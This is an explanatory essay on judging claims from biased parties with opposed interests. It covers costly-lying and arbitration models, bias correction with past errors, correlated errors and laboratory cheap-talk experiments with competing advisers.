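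In Sanesi and Vaccari's main example, a product's net benefit θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Approval is worth θ + 1 to the supporter and θ − 1 to the opponent, and a lie costs the square of its size. Suppose first that only the supporter reports. Under their rule for choosing among equilibria, the supporter tells the truth when θ is below −0.39 or above 0.39, and reports 0.39 for everything in between. At θ = −0.39, the lie has a size of 0.78 and costs 0.61, which is also what approval is worth to the supporter. For a worse product, the lie would cost more than approval is worth. A listener who hears 0.39 can infer only that θ is between −0.39 and 0.39, where it averages zero, and approves. The listener therefore mistakenly approves every product between −0.39 and 0, about 15% of all products.

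When the opponent reports too, both sources tell the truth if θ is outside the range from −0.39 to 0.39, because a lie large enough to change the decision would cost more than it gained. Inside that range, each source sometimes tells the truth and sometimes lies by a random amount. A predictable exaggeration wouldn't work, because the rival could either exaggerate slightly more or save the cost of competing. The listener approves when the midpoint of the two claims is zero or higher.

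The midpoint works here because the two sources have equal and opposite biases and equal costs of lying, and the truth is as likely to be above zero as below it. Even then, the listener can use it only to choose an option, and will sometimes choose wrongly. If lying cost the opponent more than the supporter, a milder objection could overturn some of the supporter's claims, and the midpoint would no longer be the right test.

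The bracket works better in this model because the supporter never understates the truth and the opponent never overstates it. A listener who knows the costs of lying can also narrow the bracket. Suppose the supporter claims 0.60 and the opponent claims −0.30. The supporter gains from exaggerating to 0.60 only if the truth is at least −0.26, and the opponent gains from understating to −0.30 only if the truth is at most 0.45, so the truth must be between −0.26 and 0.45.

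In the symmetric example, the listener gains from adding the opponent. The listener may now reject a good product, but mistaken approvals fall by enough to outweigh this. Sanesi and Vaccari's clearest result for sources that differ is that, for any finite bias the opponent has, the listener does better with both sources than with the supporter alone if the opponent's cost of lying is high enough. They prove that such a cost exists but don't give a formula for it. As the opponent's cost rises, both sources become truthful at almost every value of θ, even if the supporter's own cost stays the same, because the supporter then has little to gain by lying.

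They also find that a sufficiently sceptical listener can do better with one source than with two. Such a listener demands so much that the supporter has to tell nearly the whole truth, while a second source would add its own lies. A naive forecaster therefore has more to gain from hearing an opponent than a sceptical forecaster does.

Better information may also leave the three parties worse off in total. In another example from the paper, when only the supporter reports, it wins approval for slightly harmful products, those with a net benefit between −0.1 and 0. The listener loses a little, but the supporter gains more than the listener and the opponent lose together, even after subtracting the cost of lying. Total welfare is 1.5502, compared with 1.5468 if the listener always chose correctly. This matters to a regulator deciding whether to invite a second party, but not to a forecaster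 who cares only about accuracy.

The model's listener makes a single yes-or-no decision, and both sources know the truth exactly. In an extension with at least three sources, Sanesi and Vaccari show that all of them can tell the truth in equilibrium if a lone dissenter can't overturn what the others agree on.

### What a forecaster should look for

Truly opposed interests matter most to a forecaster who can't judge what each side is hiding. The forecaster can check for them by asking who would gain if the current best estimate rose and who would gain if it fell. If nobody would gain from a lower figure, nobody will look for evidence of one, even if the parties argue fiercely about other things.

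Both sides should also be informed, preferably from separate data. When one side holds all the records, its rival's figure is mostly a guess, and the most useful evidence may be what the informed side has declined to publish. A forecaster can infer less from missing evidence if the party may not have it or if publishing it is expensive.

The claims should be at least partly checkable. Nobody in 1980 could check the price of a mass-produced airbag, but an outsider could check the price of a sensor or the hours needed to install one. A forecaster can ask each side to break its figure down into parts like these, then treat any part that can't be checked as cheap talk.

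Finally, both sides should stand to lose something by lying. A false figure in testimony under oath or in accounts filed with a regulator can lead to penalties, while one in a press release may have no consequences. If only one side takes that risk, its figure deserves more weight.

A wide gap between the claims suggests that at least one of these conditions has failed. Identifying which helps the forecaster decide how much to discount each side's figure.

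## Why averaging invites exaggeration, and how to correct for bias instead

How much to discount each side's figure depends partly on how the two sides expect the forecaster to use it. If they expect the forecaster to split the difference, they have a reason to exaggerate. The same problem arises in arbitration, where a neutral person settles a dispute that negotiators could not. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) describes a "chilling effect" in which parties who expect the arbitrator to compromise tend to take extreme positions.

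### Claims written for an averager

A simple model shows how much each side will exaggerate. Suppose two parties know the true value and know that the forecaster will use the midpoint of their claims. One party, the high side, gains *v* for each unit that the estimate rises. Overstating the truth by *m* costs it (*k*/2)*m*², so doubling the overstatement quadruples the cost. That cost might be the fee of an expert willing to defend the figure, or the risk of a fine.

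Overstating by *m* raises the midpoint by only *m*/2, so the high side's net gain is

vm/2 − (k/2)m²

One more unit of overstatement brings in *v*/2 and costs *km*. The high side stops where these are equal, at *m* = *v*/(2*k*). By the same reasoning, a low side with stake *v*′ and cost *k*′ understates by *v*′/(2*k*′). The midpoint's error is half the difference between the two misstatements:

(v/k − v′/k′)/4

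The table gives four invented cases in which the true value is 100 and lying costs both sides the same.

| High side's stake | Low side's stake | Cost of lying, *k* | Claims | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 1 | 140 and 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.5 | 180 and 20 | 100 |
| 80 | 10 | 1 | 140 and 95 | 117.5 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.25 | 260 and 80 | 170 |

The midpoint is right only if both sides have the same ratio of stake to cost of lying. Lowering the cost of lying pushes the claims further apart, which doesn't move the midpoint if the ratios match but increases its error if they differ. In that case, both the claims and the midpoint's error grow without limit as the cost approaches zero.

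Matching ratios are probably unusual. A pollution rule may cost five manufacturers a great deal each, while millions of people each gain a little and have nobody paid to argue for them. One side may also have more to lose by lying. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, make the same point about combining medical studies with opposite biases. The biases cancel only if their sizes correspond to the weights the analyst gives the studies.

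### Changing the weights

In *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, Fluet and Gabuthy (2014) analyse almost the same model, but with an arbitrator who understands the parties' incentives and can choose how much weight to give each claim. The arbitrator can always recover the truth exactly, but to do so must weight each claim in proportion to the square root of the ratio of that side's cost of lying to its stake.

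With stakes of 80 and 10 and a cost of 1, the high claim should get a weight of 26% and the low claim 74%. Compared with equal weights, this reduces the high side's overstatement from 40 to 21, because its claim has less influence, and raises the low side's understatement from 5 to 7.4, because its claim has more. The claims are then 120.9 and 92.6, and their weighted average is 100.

This works only if the parties know the weights in advance. If they expect a simple average, they will claim 140 and 95, and weights of 26% and 74% then give 106.8, which is better than the simple average of 117.5 but still too high. If the parties wrote their claims for someone else, such as a regulator or a newspaper, the forecaster has to consider how they expected that audience to treat the claims.

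Another approach is to subtract the exaggeration. *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, by Emons and Fluet, compares an arbiter who hears one party with an arbiter who hears two. With stakes and costs both equal to 1, a party heard alone overstates by 1, so the arbiter subtracts 1 and learns the truth. Two parties heard together each misstate by 0.5, in opposite directions, because each has half the influence. Their average is correct, but only because the model gives them equal stakes and costs.

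Subtracting 1 doesn't change what a party gains from exaggerating by one more unit, or how the penalty for lying grows, so the party exaggerates by the same amount as before. It also has to keep exaggerating, because if it told the truth, the estimate would be 1 too low. In models of cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, subtracting a fixed amount fails because the adviser adds more to its claim.

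Emons and Fluet find two ways to reduce the exaggeration itself. If the arbiter commits to ignoring the reports half the time, the parties misstate by half as much. Having the parties report in turn can remove exaggeration altogether, because the second party punishes an inflated claim by distorting its own, but there is still another equilibrium in which both sides exaggerate. A forecaster can't commit to much in a public dispute, but one known to rely heavily on independent evidence gives the parties less reason to exaggerate.

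### Making the arbitrator choose one offer

Final-offer arbitration is a different remedy. Each party submits one number and the arbitrator must choose one of them, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. According to Powers, Stevens proposed this method in 1966, and Major League Baseball adopted it for salary disputes in 1975.

Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out what the parties should offer. The arbitrator has a private view of the fair settlement and picks the nearer offer. The parties don't know that view, but they know how likely each possible view is. Call the low offer *a*, the high offer *b* and their midpoint *M*. Let *F*(*M*) be the probability that the arbitrator's view is below *M*, and *f*(*M*) the probability density at *M*. The low offer wins when the arbitrator's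 view is below *M*, so the expected award is

a·F(M) + b·[1 − F(M)]

If the high side raises its offer by a small unit, it gains that unit whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − *F*(*M*). But the midpoint also rises by half a unit. This lowers the high side's chance of winning by *f*(*M*)/2, and each lost win costs it *b* − *a*. The high side therefore stops raising its offer when

1 − F(M) = (b − a)·f(M)/2

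The low side faces the same trade-off in reverse, and stops when

F(M) = (b − a)·f(M)/2

The right-hand sides are identical, so *F*(*M*) must be one half. The offers are therefore centred on the median of the arbitrator's possible views, and the gap between them is

b − a = 1/f(median)

If the arbitrator's view is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gap between the offers is σ√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations. Suppose the parties expect the arbitrator's view to be around 100, with a standard deviation of 16. Their offers will be about 80 and 120. If the high side asked for 122 instead, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 47.5% and the expected award would be just below 100. If it asked for 110, it would win 62% of the time, but the expected award would be only 98.7.

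Brams and Merrill found that the two parties' offers do not converge on the median, even though both parties are trying to win over the same arbitrator. Farber found that the offers move further apart as the parties become less sure of the arbitrator's view. He also found that the party more afraid of losing makes the more reasonable offer, which would move the midpoint of the offers away from the median and towards the other side. Powers cites work by Dickinson showing that optimism on both sides widens the gap between the offers.

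If each side cares only about the expected award, a party with eight times as much at stake makes the same offer, because a larger stake scales its possible gains and losses equally. This removes the main problem with averaging, but it doesn't make the offers accurate, because they are centred on what the parties expect the arbitrator to think. If the true value is 130 and everyone expects the arbitrator to think it is about 100, the offers are still 80 and 120, both below the true value.

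Some changes to the procedure bring the offers closer together. Powers shows that when two amounts are in dispute, an arbitrator who must accept one party's whole package can get more moderate offers than one who rules on each amount separately. If both amounts have a standard deviation of 16 and a correlation of 0.5, each offer is 17 from the centre with packages and 20 with separate rulings. *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* presents a combined procedure in which the arbitrator picks the nearer offer if their own view falls between the two, and otherwise imposes that view. If the possible views are symmetric around a single peak, both offers converge on the median. But converged offers are no better as evidence, because they only show more precisely what the parties expect the arbitrator to think.

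In these models the arbitrator has the information and the parties try to guess it. Gibbons (1988), in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*, instead considers an arbitrator who learns from the offers, which is closer to a forecaster's position. Fluet and Gabuthy also assume that only the parties know the truth, and in their model final-offer arbitration is less accurate than a weighted compromise. With the stakes of 80 and 10 used above, each side would misstate by 8.9 and the arbitrator would pick the low offer 89% of the time. The award would always be wrong by 8.9, and on average it would be 6.9 too low. A forecaster who adopted whichever claim seemed more reasonable would make the same kind of error. Real arbitrators don't simply split the difference either. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that arbitrators give the offers less weight when the offers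 are far apart.

### Subtracting the bias

If the two sides have made similar claims before, a forecaster can use their records to correct the new claims instead of choosing one or averaging them. The forecaster can subtract each side's average past error from its claim, then give more weight to the side whose errors vary less.

Suppose the high side claims 100 and the low side claims 40. In earlier disputes, the high side overshot by 40 on average and the low side undershot by 5. The standard deviations of their errors were 15 and 10.

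| | Claim | Average past error | Corrected claim | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High side | 100 | +40 | 60 | 15 | 31% |
| Low side | 40 | −5 | 45 | 10 | 69% |

Each weight is proportional to one divided by the square of its standard deviation, which gives the most precise combination when the remaining errors are independent. The combined estimate is 0.31 × 60 + 0.69 × 45, or about 50. Its standard deviation is the square root of 1/(1/15² + 1/10²), or about 8.3. If the errors are normally distributed, the 90% range is 36 to 63.

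This whole range is below 70, the midpoint of the original claims. It also extends below the lower claim, because the low side has missed by more than 5 in both directions. There is about a 12% chance that the truth is below 40 and less than a 1% chance that it is above 70, even though the gap between the claims makes the upper half of the bracket look as likely as the lower half.

Nearly all the improvement comes from the subtraction. A simple average of the corrected claims would be 52.5, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so the weights make little difference. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages often outperform more complicated weighting schemes, partly because analysts have to estimate the weights and get them slightly wrong. If the records are short, a forecaster should probably correct both claims and then weight them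 equally.

Short records also make the bias estimates uncertain. If each average comes from only three past disputes, the standard deviations in the example rise from 15 and 10 to about 17 and 12, and the 90% range widens to 34–65. Even that range is too narrow, because three cases give a poor estimate of how much a party's errors vary.

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, found that correcting for past errors can improve a forecast more than averaging does, even when nobody has a financial interest in the answer. They used a classic example, two statistical forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles in 1953. The better forecast had a mean squared error of 188, and the average of the two had 150. The average's errors tended to persist from one month to the next, and adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast cut the mean squared error to 103.

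They also tested corrections on a survey of professional forecasters of the US economy, and found that removing about half of the last error was a good starting point. The benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, or when the last known error was old. They warn that a correction may not improve a forecast at all if its size has to be estimated. Disputes about new technology can be years apart, so the forecaster's evidence of bias may be out of date. Unless a side's record is long and recent, removing only part of its average past error is safer than removing all of it.

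Medical researchers have used a similar method when the biases are uncertain. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, re-analysed eight studies of an injection for pregnant women whose blood type can lead them to develop antibodies that harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial. Four assessors judged how far each flaw in each study might have distorted the result, and gave a range that they thought had a two-in-three chance of containing the true distortion. After adjustment, the estimated odds that a treated woman would develop the antibodies fell only slightly, from 28% to 25% of an untreated woman's odds, but the 95% interval widened from 17–46% to 11–56%. A forecaster who subtracts an uncertain bias without widening the range will be overconfident.

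### Where estimates of bias come from

The best evidence of a party's bias is how its past claims about the same kind of quantity compared with the actual outcomes. The forecaster must decide whether to measure the errors in units or in percentages, a distinction Turner and colleagues also make. A party that claimed 100 when the truth was 60 overshot by 40, or by two-thirds. If it now claims 50, subtracting 40 gives 10, while dividing by 1.67 gives 30. Past disputes of different sizes can show which pattern fits better. Records may also be selective. If regulators drop the rules that look most expensive, nobody finds out what those rules would have cost.

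When a party has no track record, evidence about similar parties may help. Villner and Bottai describe analyses in which O'Rourke and colleagues adjusted the results of observational medical studies because separate research had found that the median study of that kind overstated the treatment's effect by 30%. Similar evidence exists about pollsters' clients and drug companies.

A party's stake and how much it has to lose by lying are a rougher guide to its bias. In the model above, doubling a party's stake doubles its exaggeration, so its record in small disputes may understate its bias in a large one. A party that has always had an opponent may also exaggerate more when it speaks alone. Parties should exaggerate less when they have more to lose by lying. If a company gives one figure in accounts that its directors must sign and a higher one in a press release, the difference is a direct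 estimate of the extra bias in the press release. If one side has a lot to lose by lying, the other may also exaggerate less, as in Sanesi and Vaccari's model.

A claim against interest is a statement that goes against the speaker's own financial interests, such as an industry group's admission that a new rule will be cheap. Such claims are useful because biased parties rarely make them when they are false. Suppose a forecaster thinks a rule is equally likely to be cheap or expensive. An industry group says "expensive" 98% of the time when the rule is expensive, and 60% of the time when it is cheap. If the group says "expensive", the probability that the rule is expensive rises only from 50% to 62%. If it says "cheap", the probability that the rule is cheap rises from 50% to 95%.

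Correcting for bias works only if the forecaster has identified the stakeholder's interest correctly. A manufacturer that already sells a compliant product may want a strict rule because it would hurt competitors more, so a low cost estimate serves its interest. A company that tells a regulator that a rule will be ruinous may also reassure its investors that the expense is manageable. Both statements may be biased, but together they are informative because the same people, with the same data, had reason to err in opposite directions. A single dissenting employee is weaker evidence than an official admission, since a large industry will usually contain someone who disagrees with it.

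Bets and binding offers make lying more expensive. With a stake of 80 and a cost of *k* = 1, a party that expects an average overstates by 40. If it also had to pay a penalty that raised *k* to 4, it would overstate by only 10. A fixed-price contract has a similar effect, since a supplier that offers to deliver 100,000 airbags at $266 each stands to lose money if they cost more to make. But the bet has to be large compared with the interest it is meant to offset. A company with $100 million riding on a regulator's decision could treat a lost $10,000 bet as an advertising expense. A party that controls the outcome may also be able to win the bet by changing the outcome, for example by designing a more expensive airbag.

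### When the direction of the bias is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know which way a party leans can't correct for that party's bias. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) describes a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which a company manager reports earnings to investors who don't know the manager's motives. A manager about to sell shares wants a high share price, while one about to receive options may want a low one. Investors can correct for the average bias but not for a particular manager's, so they give the report less weight.

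Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to be about 60, with a standard deviation of 20, and a party knows the true value. If the forecaster fully believed the party, the party would distort its claim up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20. In equilibrium, the forecaster should move only 68% of the way from 60 to the claim, so a claim of 100 leads to an estimate of 87. Because the claim has less influence, the party distorts it less, with a standard deviation of about 14. The forecaster's typical error is 11, but it would be zero if the forecaster knew the party's motive and could subtract the exact distortion.

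According to *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019), when investors understand a manager's incentives better, they react more strongly to the manager's report, and the manager biases it more. Better independent information about the company reduces the bias, because investors rely on the report less. So a party's bias may grow after its audience learns to correct for it, and a forecaster who relies on the party's record from before that change will correct too little.

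### When the errors move together

The worked example also assumed that the errors left after correction are independent. They won't be if both sides relied on the same outdated cost data. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the high side's weight falls from 31% to 14%, the estimate falls from 50 to 47, and the standard deviation rises from 8.3 to 9.8. The low side's corrected claim has a standard deviation of 10 on its own, so including the high side's claim barely reduces the uncertainty.

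Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of sources with dependent errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If every source is equally precise and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, two sources provide as much information as 1.33 independent ones, and adding more sources never brings the total above two. Ten trade associations that all use the same consultant's report may therefore provide little more information than one.

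The two sides' errors can also be negatively correlated. If both sides exaggerate more when a dispute becomes heated, one side's claim will be unusually high when the other's is unusually low, and the errors will partly cancel. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation in the example falls to 6.0.

Correlations are difficult to estimate from a few past disputes, and *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to dependence. In the worked example, a correlation above 0.67 gives the high side a negative weight, and a correlation of 0.9 produces an estimate of 35, well below both corrected claims. These results are correct if the correlation is known exactly, but a forecaster who has guessed it shouldn't trust them. It is safer to keep both weights positive and widen the range.

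### The forecaster's own prejudice

One objection is that this method replaces the parties' biases with the forecaster's. Someone who distrusts the car industry can assume that carmakers overstate costs by 60%, adjust their figure accordingly and present the result as objective. Villner and Bottai acknowledge this risk in medical research, where an expert's mistaken assumptions about bias carry over into the adjusted result.

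Splitting the difference is itself a judgement about bias, because it assumes that the two sides are equally biased in opposite directions. Usually nobody has checked that assumption against past cases. Turner and colleagues defend their method on similar grounds, arguing that analysts who leave out weak studies and treat the rest as perfect are making even stronger judgements that are harder to see.

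Forecasters can limit their own influence by estimating each side's bias before they see its current claim, and by using the same kind of evidence for both sides. Turner and colleagues recommend that, where possible, assessors judge studies without knowing the results. For politically sensitive decisions, they suggest that stakeholders approve the assessors in advance and that the assessors' judgements be open to the public. In a dispute between two lobbies, each could propose some of the assessors.

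Using several assessors also shows how much the result depends on personal opinion. When Turner and colleagues repeated their analysis with each assessor's judgements separately, the four estimates put the treated women's odds at between 25% and 31% of the untreated women's. That narrow range is reassuring, but the assessors were the paper's own authors, who had discussed the studies together and had no stake in the answer. People on opposite sides of an industrial dispute would probably disagree much more.

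A forecaster can also report how much the estimate depends on each assumption. In the worked example, changing the high side's assumed bias by 10 moves the estimate by about 3, while changing the low side's by 10 moves it by about 7. The estimate would reach the midpoint of 70 only if the high side had undershot by 26 instead of overshooting by 40, or if the low side had undershot by 34 instead of 5. Readers who think the forecaster has been unfair to one side can then check whether the record supports changing that side's assumed bias by that much.

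## Laboratory experiments with competing advisers

Laboratory experimenters can choose the true value, give each adviser a known bias, and add or remove a rival. They can therefore measure how much people exaggerate and how well listeners allow for it, which a forecaster usually has to guess. Most subjects in these experiments are students who earn between $10 and $40 and often learn the right answer after each round, so the results are better evidence about how people reason with biased claims than about how much an industry will distort its claims when billions of dollars are at stake.

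### How far advisers exaggerate

In experiments, biased advisers reveal more than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. In a survey of the field, Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment by Cai and Wang in which the advisers' bias was so large that, according to the model, listeners should have ignored them. The advisers were still more truthful than predicted, and the listeners were more trusting. Economists call this overcommunication and have found it in many experiments with a single adviser.

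Competition seems to reduce this honesty over time. Minozzi and Woon (2016) showed two advisers a whole number between −100 and 100 and let each claim anything from −150 to 150. Each adviser's bias was private. Both advisers consistently exaggerated, and listeners did well by averaging the two claims. But the exaggeration grew over 24 or 32 rounds, and communication broke down. In another experiment, Minozzi and Woon used priming and labels to change how reluctant subjects were to lie. By the last round, subjects in both conditions were persistently exaggerating. So averaging may have worked early on because advisers hadn't yet learned how much they could gain by exaggerating.

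Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, measured exaggeration in more detail with 249 students at New York University. In each round, two advisers saw a random point on each of two circles and recommended a point on each to a listener, who then chose a point on each. Every player had an ideal point on each circle. The listener's was the random point, and the advisers' were up to 60 degrees away from it, in directions that everyone knew. Players earned $20 if the choices landed exactly on their ideal points and lost $8 for every 45 degrees of distance, down to a minimum of $5. The experimenters paid each student for two randomly chosen rounds.

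For each of three versions of the game, the table shows a circle on which the two advisers' biases were in different directions.

| Advisers' biases | Average exaggeration | Exaggeration as a share of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and +60° | 0° and +50° | About 80% |
| −30° and +50° | −29° and +50° | About 100% |
| −45° and +45° | −61° and +62° | About 140% |

An adviser gains little by exaggerating against an unbiased rival, because a sensible listener will follow the rival. If the rival is equally biased, the adviser can expect the listener to average the two claims. Vespa and Wilson compared these results with a companion experiment and concluded that advisers exaggerate more when listeners average the claims, as predicted by a model in which advisers expect averaging. An adviser must overstate by at least 90 degrees to move the midpoint by 45, and Vespa and Wilson note that advisers could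 have gained by exaggerating more than they did.

One possible objection to these games is that subjects can usually send only numbers, while lobbies also argue in words. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, point out that it was unclear whether such limited messages are enough to study overcommunication.

### How listeners combine two claims

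Vespa and Wilson's listeners mostly weighted the two advisers' claims unequally. When the biases were −30 and +50 degrees, the most common strategy was to give the less biased adviser a weight of about five-eighths. This is the right weight if both advisers exaggerate in proportion to their biases. For example, if the true point is at 100 degrees and each adviser exaggerates by exactly their bias, the claims are 70 and 150. Their midpoint is 110, but five-eighths of 70 plus three-eighths of 150 is 100.

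When listeners had to estimate a point on a circle and one of the two advisers had no bias, just over half gave that adviser at least 95% of the weight. Some of the others averaged the two equally, even though they knew only one adviser had a reason to mislead them. Vespa and Wilson call this averaging false equivalence.

Listeners were also fairly good at interpreting claims from two advisers biased in the same direction. In the two versions with such advisers, 51% and 62% of listeners started from the less exaggerated claim and subtracted a fixed amount, often close to the less biased adviser's bias. A large minority averaged the claims instead.

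Listeners did much worse at using one question to learn about another. When two advisers lean equally in the same direction on one circle, the gap between their claims shows which of them is exaggerating more. The listener then knows whose claim to discount more heavily on the other circle, where the advisers lean in opposite directions. Vespa and Wilson found no sign that listeners used this information. A forecaster would make the same mistake by judging a trade association's cost estimate without checking how far the association had stretched its figures on jobs or fuel use.

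Vespa and Wilson scored listeners in each version from 0%, for choices no better than uninformed ones, to 100%, for finding the exact truth. Listeners averaged 77% when each adviser was unbiased on one circle. They found the exact point on both circles, one of 129,600 possible combinations, in 58 of 240 attempts. The average fell to 56% with biases of 30 and 50 degrees and to 39% when all the biases were 45 degrees. In those two versions, the best choices that treated each circle separately would have scored 75% and 59%, and using all the information would have scored 81% and 72%.

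Part of the 39% score comes from the experiment's design. When both advisers exaggerated a great deal, the truth no longer lay on the shorter arc of the circle between their claims. In that version, the listener chose a point on the wrong side of the circle in 28% of cases, an error that has no equivalent in a dispute over a price.

Other people are less willing to average. Larrick and Soll's 2006 paper, which contains the averaging guarantee, also reports four experiments on whether people understand it. Subjects saw either summaries of two judges' accuracy or the judges' individual estimates of the same quantities. Many wrongly expected the average of the two judges' estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge. This mistake was less common when the judges' estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth more often, and when the presentation made this easier to see.

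These results are consistent if people average when they can see why errors should cancel. In Vespa and Wilson's game, listeners saw a diagram of the two advisers' opposing biases, while Larrick and Soll's subjects had to work out that one judge's overestimate could offset another's underestimate.

### Whether a second adviser helps

Cheap talk theory predicts that a listener can learn more from two opposed advisers than from one. Most experiments in which the advisers argue over a single quantity have not found this.

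The largest test is in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, by Battaglini, Lai, Lim and Wang. They recruited 320 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology for their main sessions. In the version closest to a forecaster's problem, 120 of them played in groups of two advisers and one listener. Both advisers saw a number between 0 and 100, and each recommended a number to the listener, who could choose any number. One adviser wanted the choice to be higher than the true number and the other wanted it to be lower, by 10 in some sessions and 20 in others. Another 80 students played a version with one adviser. Sessions lasted 30 rounds, and students earned about $16 on average.

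Listeners with two advisers did not earn significantly more than listeners with one, at either level of bias. Battaglini and his co-authors explain this as a confusion effect. Listeners tend to follow a single recommendation, which avoids the worst errors because even an exaggerated claim tends to be high when the truth is high. When they hear two conflicting recommendations, they tend to ignore both and choose a number near the middle of the scale.

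When the biases were 20, almost 11% of choices were within half a point of 50, although the true number was that close to 50 only 0.5% of the time. On average, listeners chose about 66 when the true number was 80 and about 30 when it was 20. With biases of 10, they chose about 75 and 24 for the same true numbers. Some of those who chose 50 may have been taking the midpoint of claims of 0 and 100 rather than ignoring the advisers, but either way their choice was almost useless as a guide to the true number.

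The students' behaviour was also closer to Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium than to Krishna and Morgan's best equilibrium. In Krishna and Morgan's, the listener learns the truth whether the biases are 10 or 20. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's, a listener who hears conflicting claims treats them as uninformative and chooses 50, so larger biases do more damage.

Minozzi and Woon (2019) had advisers speak in turn, as in Krishna and Morgan's model. They varied the number of advisers, the size of the biases and whether the two advisers leaned in the same or opposite directions. The second opinion never helped. Listeners extracted the same amount of information in every condition, and more than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon attribute this to advisers adding an exaggeration to the truth and listeners correctly subtracting it. A listener who can do that with one adviser has little left to learn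 from a second who knows the same facts.

In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) tested whether a second adviser is more useful when lying is expensive. They had 192 students in Trento play a game similar to Sanesi and Vaccari's model. In each of 30 rounds, the computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero. The listener guessed whether it was positive or negative and earned 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one, with 100 points worth one euro. One adviser earned 1,200 points if the listener guessed positive and 400 otherwise, and the other adviser had the opposite incentive. Each unit of misreporting cost an adviser about 8 points, so misreporting by more than 96 would have cost more than it could earn.

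Listeners guessed wrongly 27.8% of the time with one adviser and 26.0% with two, and their decisions did not differ significantly. Advisers told the exact truth in 56.5% of reports when alone and 49.2% when both spoke. The average misstatement was about 9.6 in both cases, so two advisers together spent about twice as much on lying as one.

The listeners' response to disagreement explains much of this. When both advisers reported positive numbers or both reported negative ones, listeners followed them about 98% of the time. When the reports conflicted, listeners guessed negative 51% of the time, roughly as often as if they had tossed a coin. In one equilibrium, as in Sanesi and Vaccari's model, the listener goes by the sign of the midpoint of the two reports. If advisers had lied as much as that equilibrium predicts, this rule would have been right only 62% of the time. The students did better,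 guessing correctly 74% of the time, because the advisers lied less than predicted.

Rivalry can do more harm when the two parties make claims about different things. In *Trust me* (2022), Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter studied sellers who each knew the quality of their own product and sent messages to buyers. Sellers and buyers did worse when sellers competed. Sellers with poor products lied more often, even if lying was costly to them, and buyers trusted messages they should have doubted. A seller in this game can't expose a rival's false claim about the rival's own product, whereas a carmaker and an insurer arguing over the price of the same airbag can contradict each other.

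The results improve when the question has two parts and each adviser is trustworthy about one of them. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, turned Battaglini's budget argument into a simple game. The truth was one cell in a two-by-two grid, and the listener had to pick it. One adviser shared the listener's interests on left versus right and the other on up versus down, although neither adviser's favourite cell was the listener's. The 492 subjects were students at National Taiwan University, who played 50 rounds and earned about $28 each.

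Over the last 30 rounds, listeners found the right cell 39% of the time with one adviser and 48% with two, compared with 25% for random guessing. In another version, each adviser's favourite cell always matched the listener's on that adviser's part of the question, and listeners succeeded 45% of the time with one adviser and 73% with two. The biggest gain came from limiting what advisers could say. When one could speak only about left or right and the other only about up or down, listeners in the first version succeeded 84% of the time instead of 48%.

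The technique depends on the two answers being compatible. When Lai and colleagues removed one of the four cells, so that two honest-sounding reports could together indicate a cell that didn't exist, success on a stricter measure fell from 84% to 50%. Ambrus and Takahashi's theory predicts this kind of difficulty.

### Known bias and missing evidence

In most of these games, listeners learn from the computer exactly how biased each adviser is. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Students saw a jar of coins only from a distance and estimated the coins' value with help from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

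Advisers who wanted high estimates suggested about $20 on average when the estimators didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. The average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18. After disclosure, estimators subtracted about $6 from the advice instead of about $3, but they would have needed to subtract about $7 to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and their advisers better off.

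Cain and his co-authors suggest that disclosure may make advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, because the listener has been warned. Advisers may also exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. Each estimator in this experiment heard from only one adviser, so it doesn't show whether an opposing adviser would have kept the claims down. It does show that knowing the direction of a bias doesn't tell a listener how much to correct for it. Vespa and Wilson's listeners, who knew the size of the bias in degrees and saw the outcome of each round, did much better.

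Chung and Harbaugh (2019), in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, studied an adviser, such as a salesperson, who recommends one of two products to a customer who may also buy nothing. Customers who knew that the salesperson earned a higher commission on one product partly discounted a recommendation to buy it. When customers didn't know whether there was such a commission, salespeople who had one lied more often, and unbiased salespeople tended to recommend the other product to avoid looking biased. A claim that seems to go against the speaker's suspected interest may therefore be an attempt to look trustworthy.

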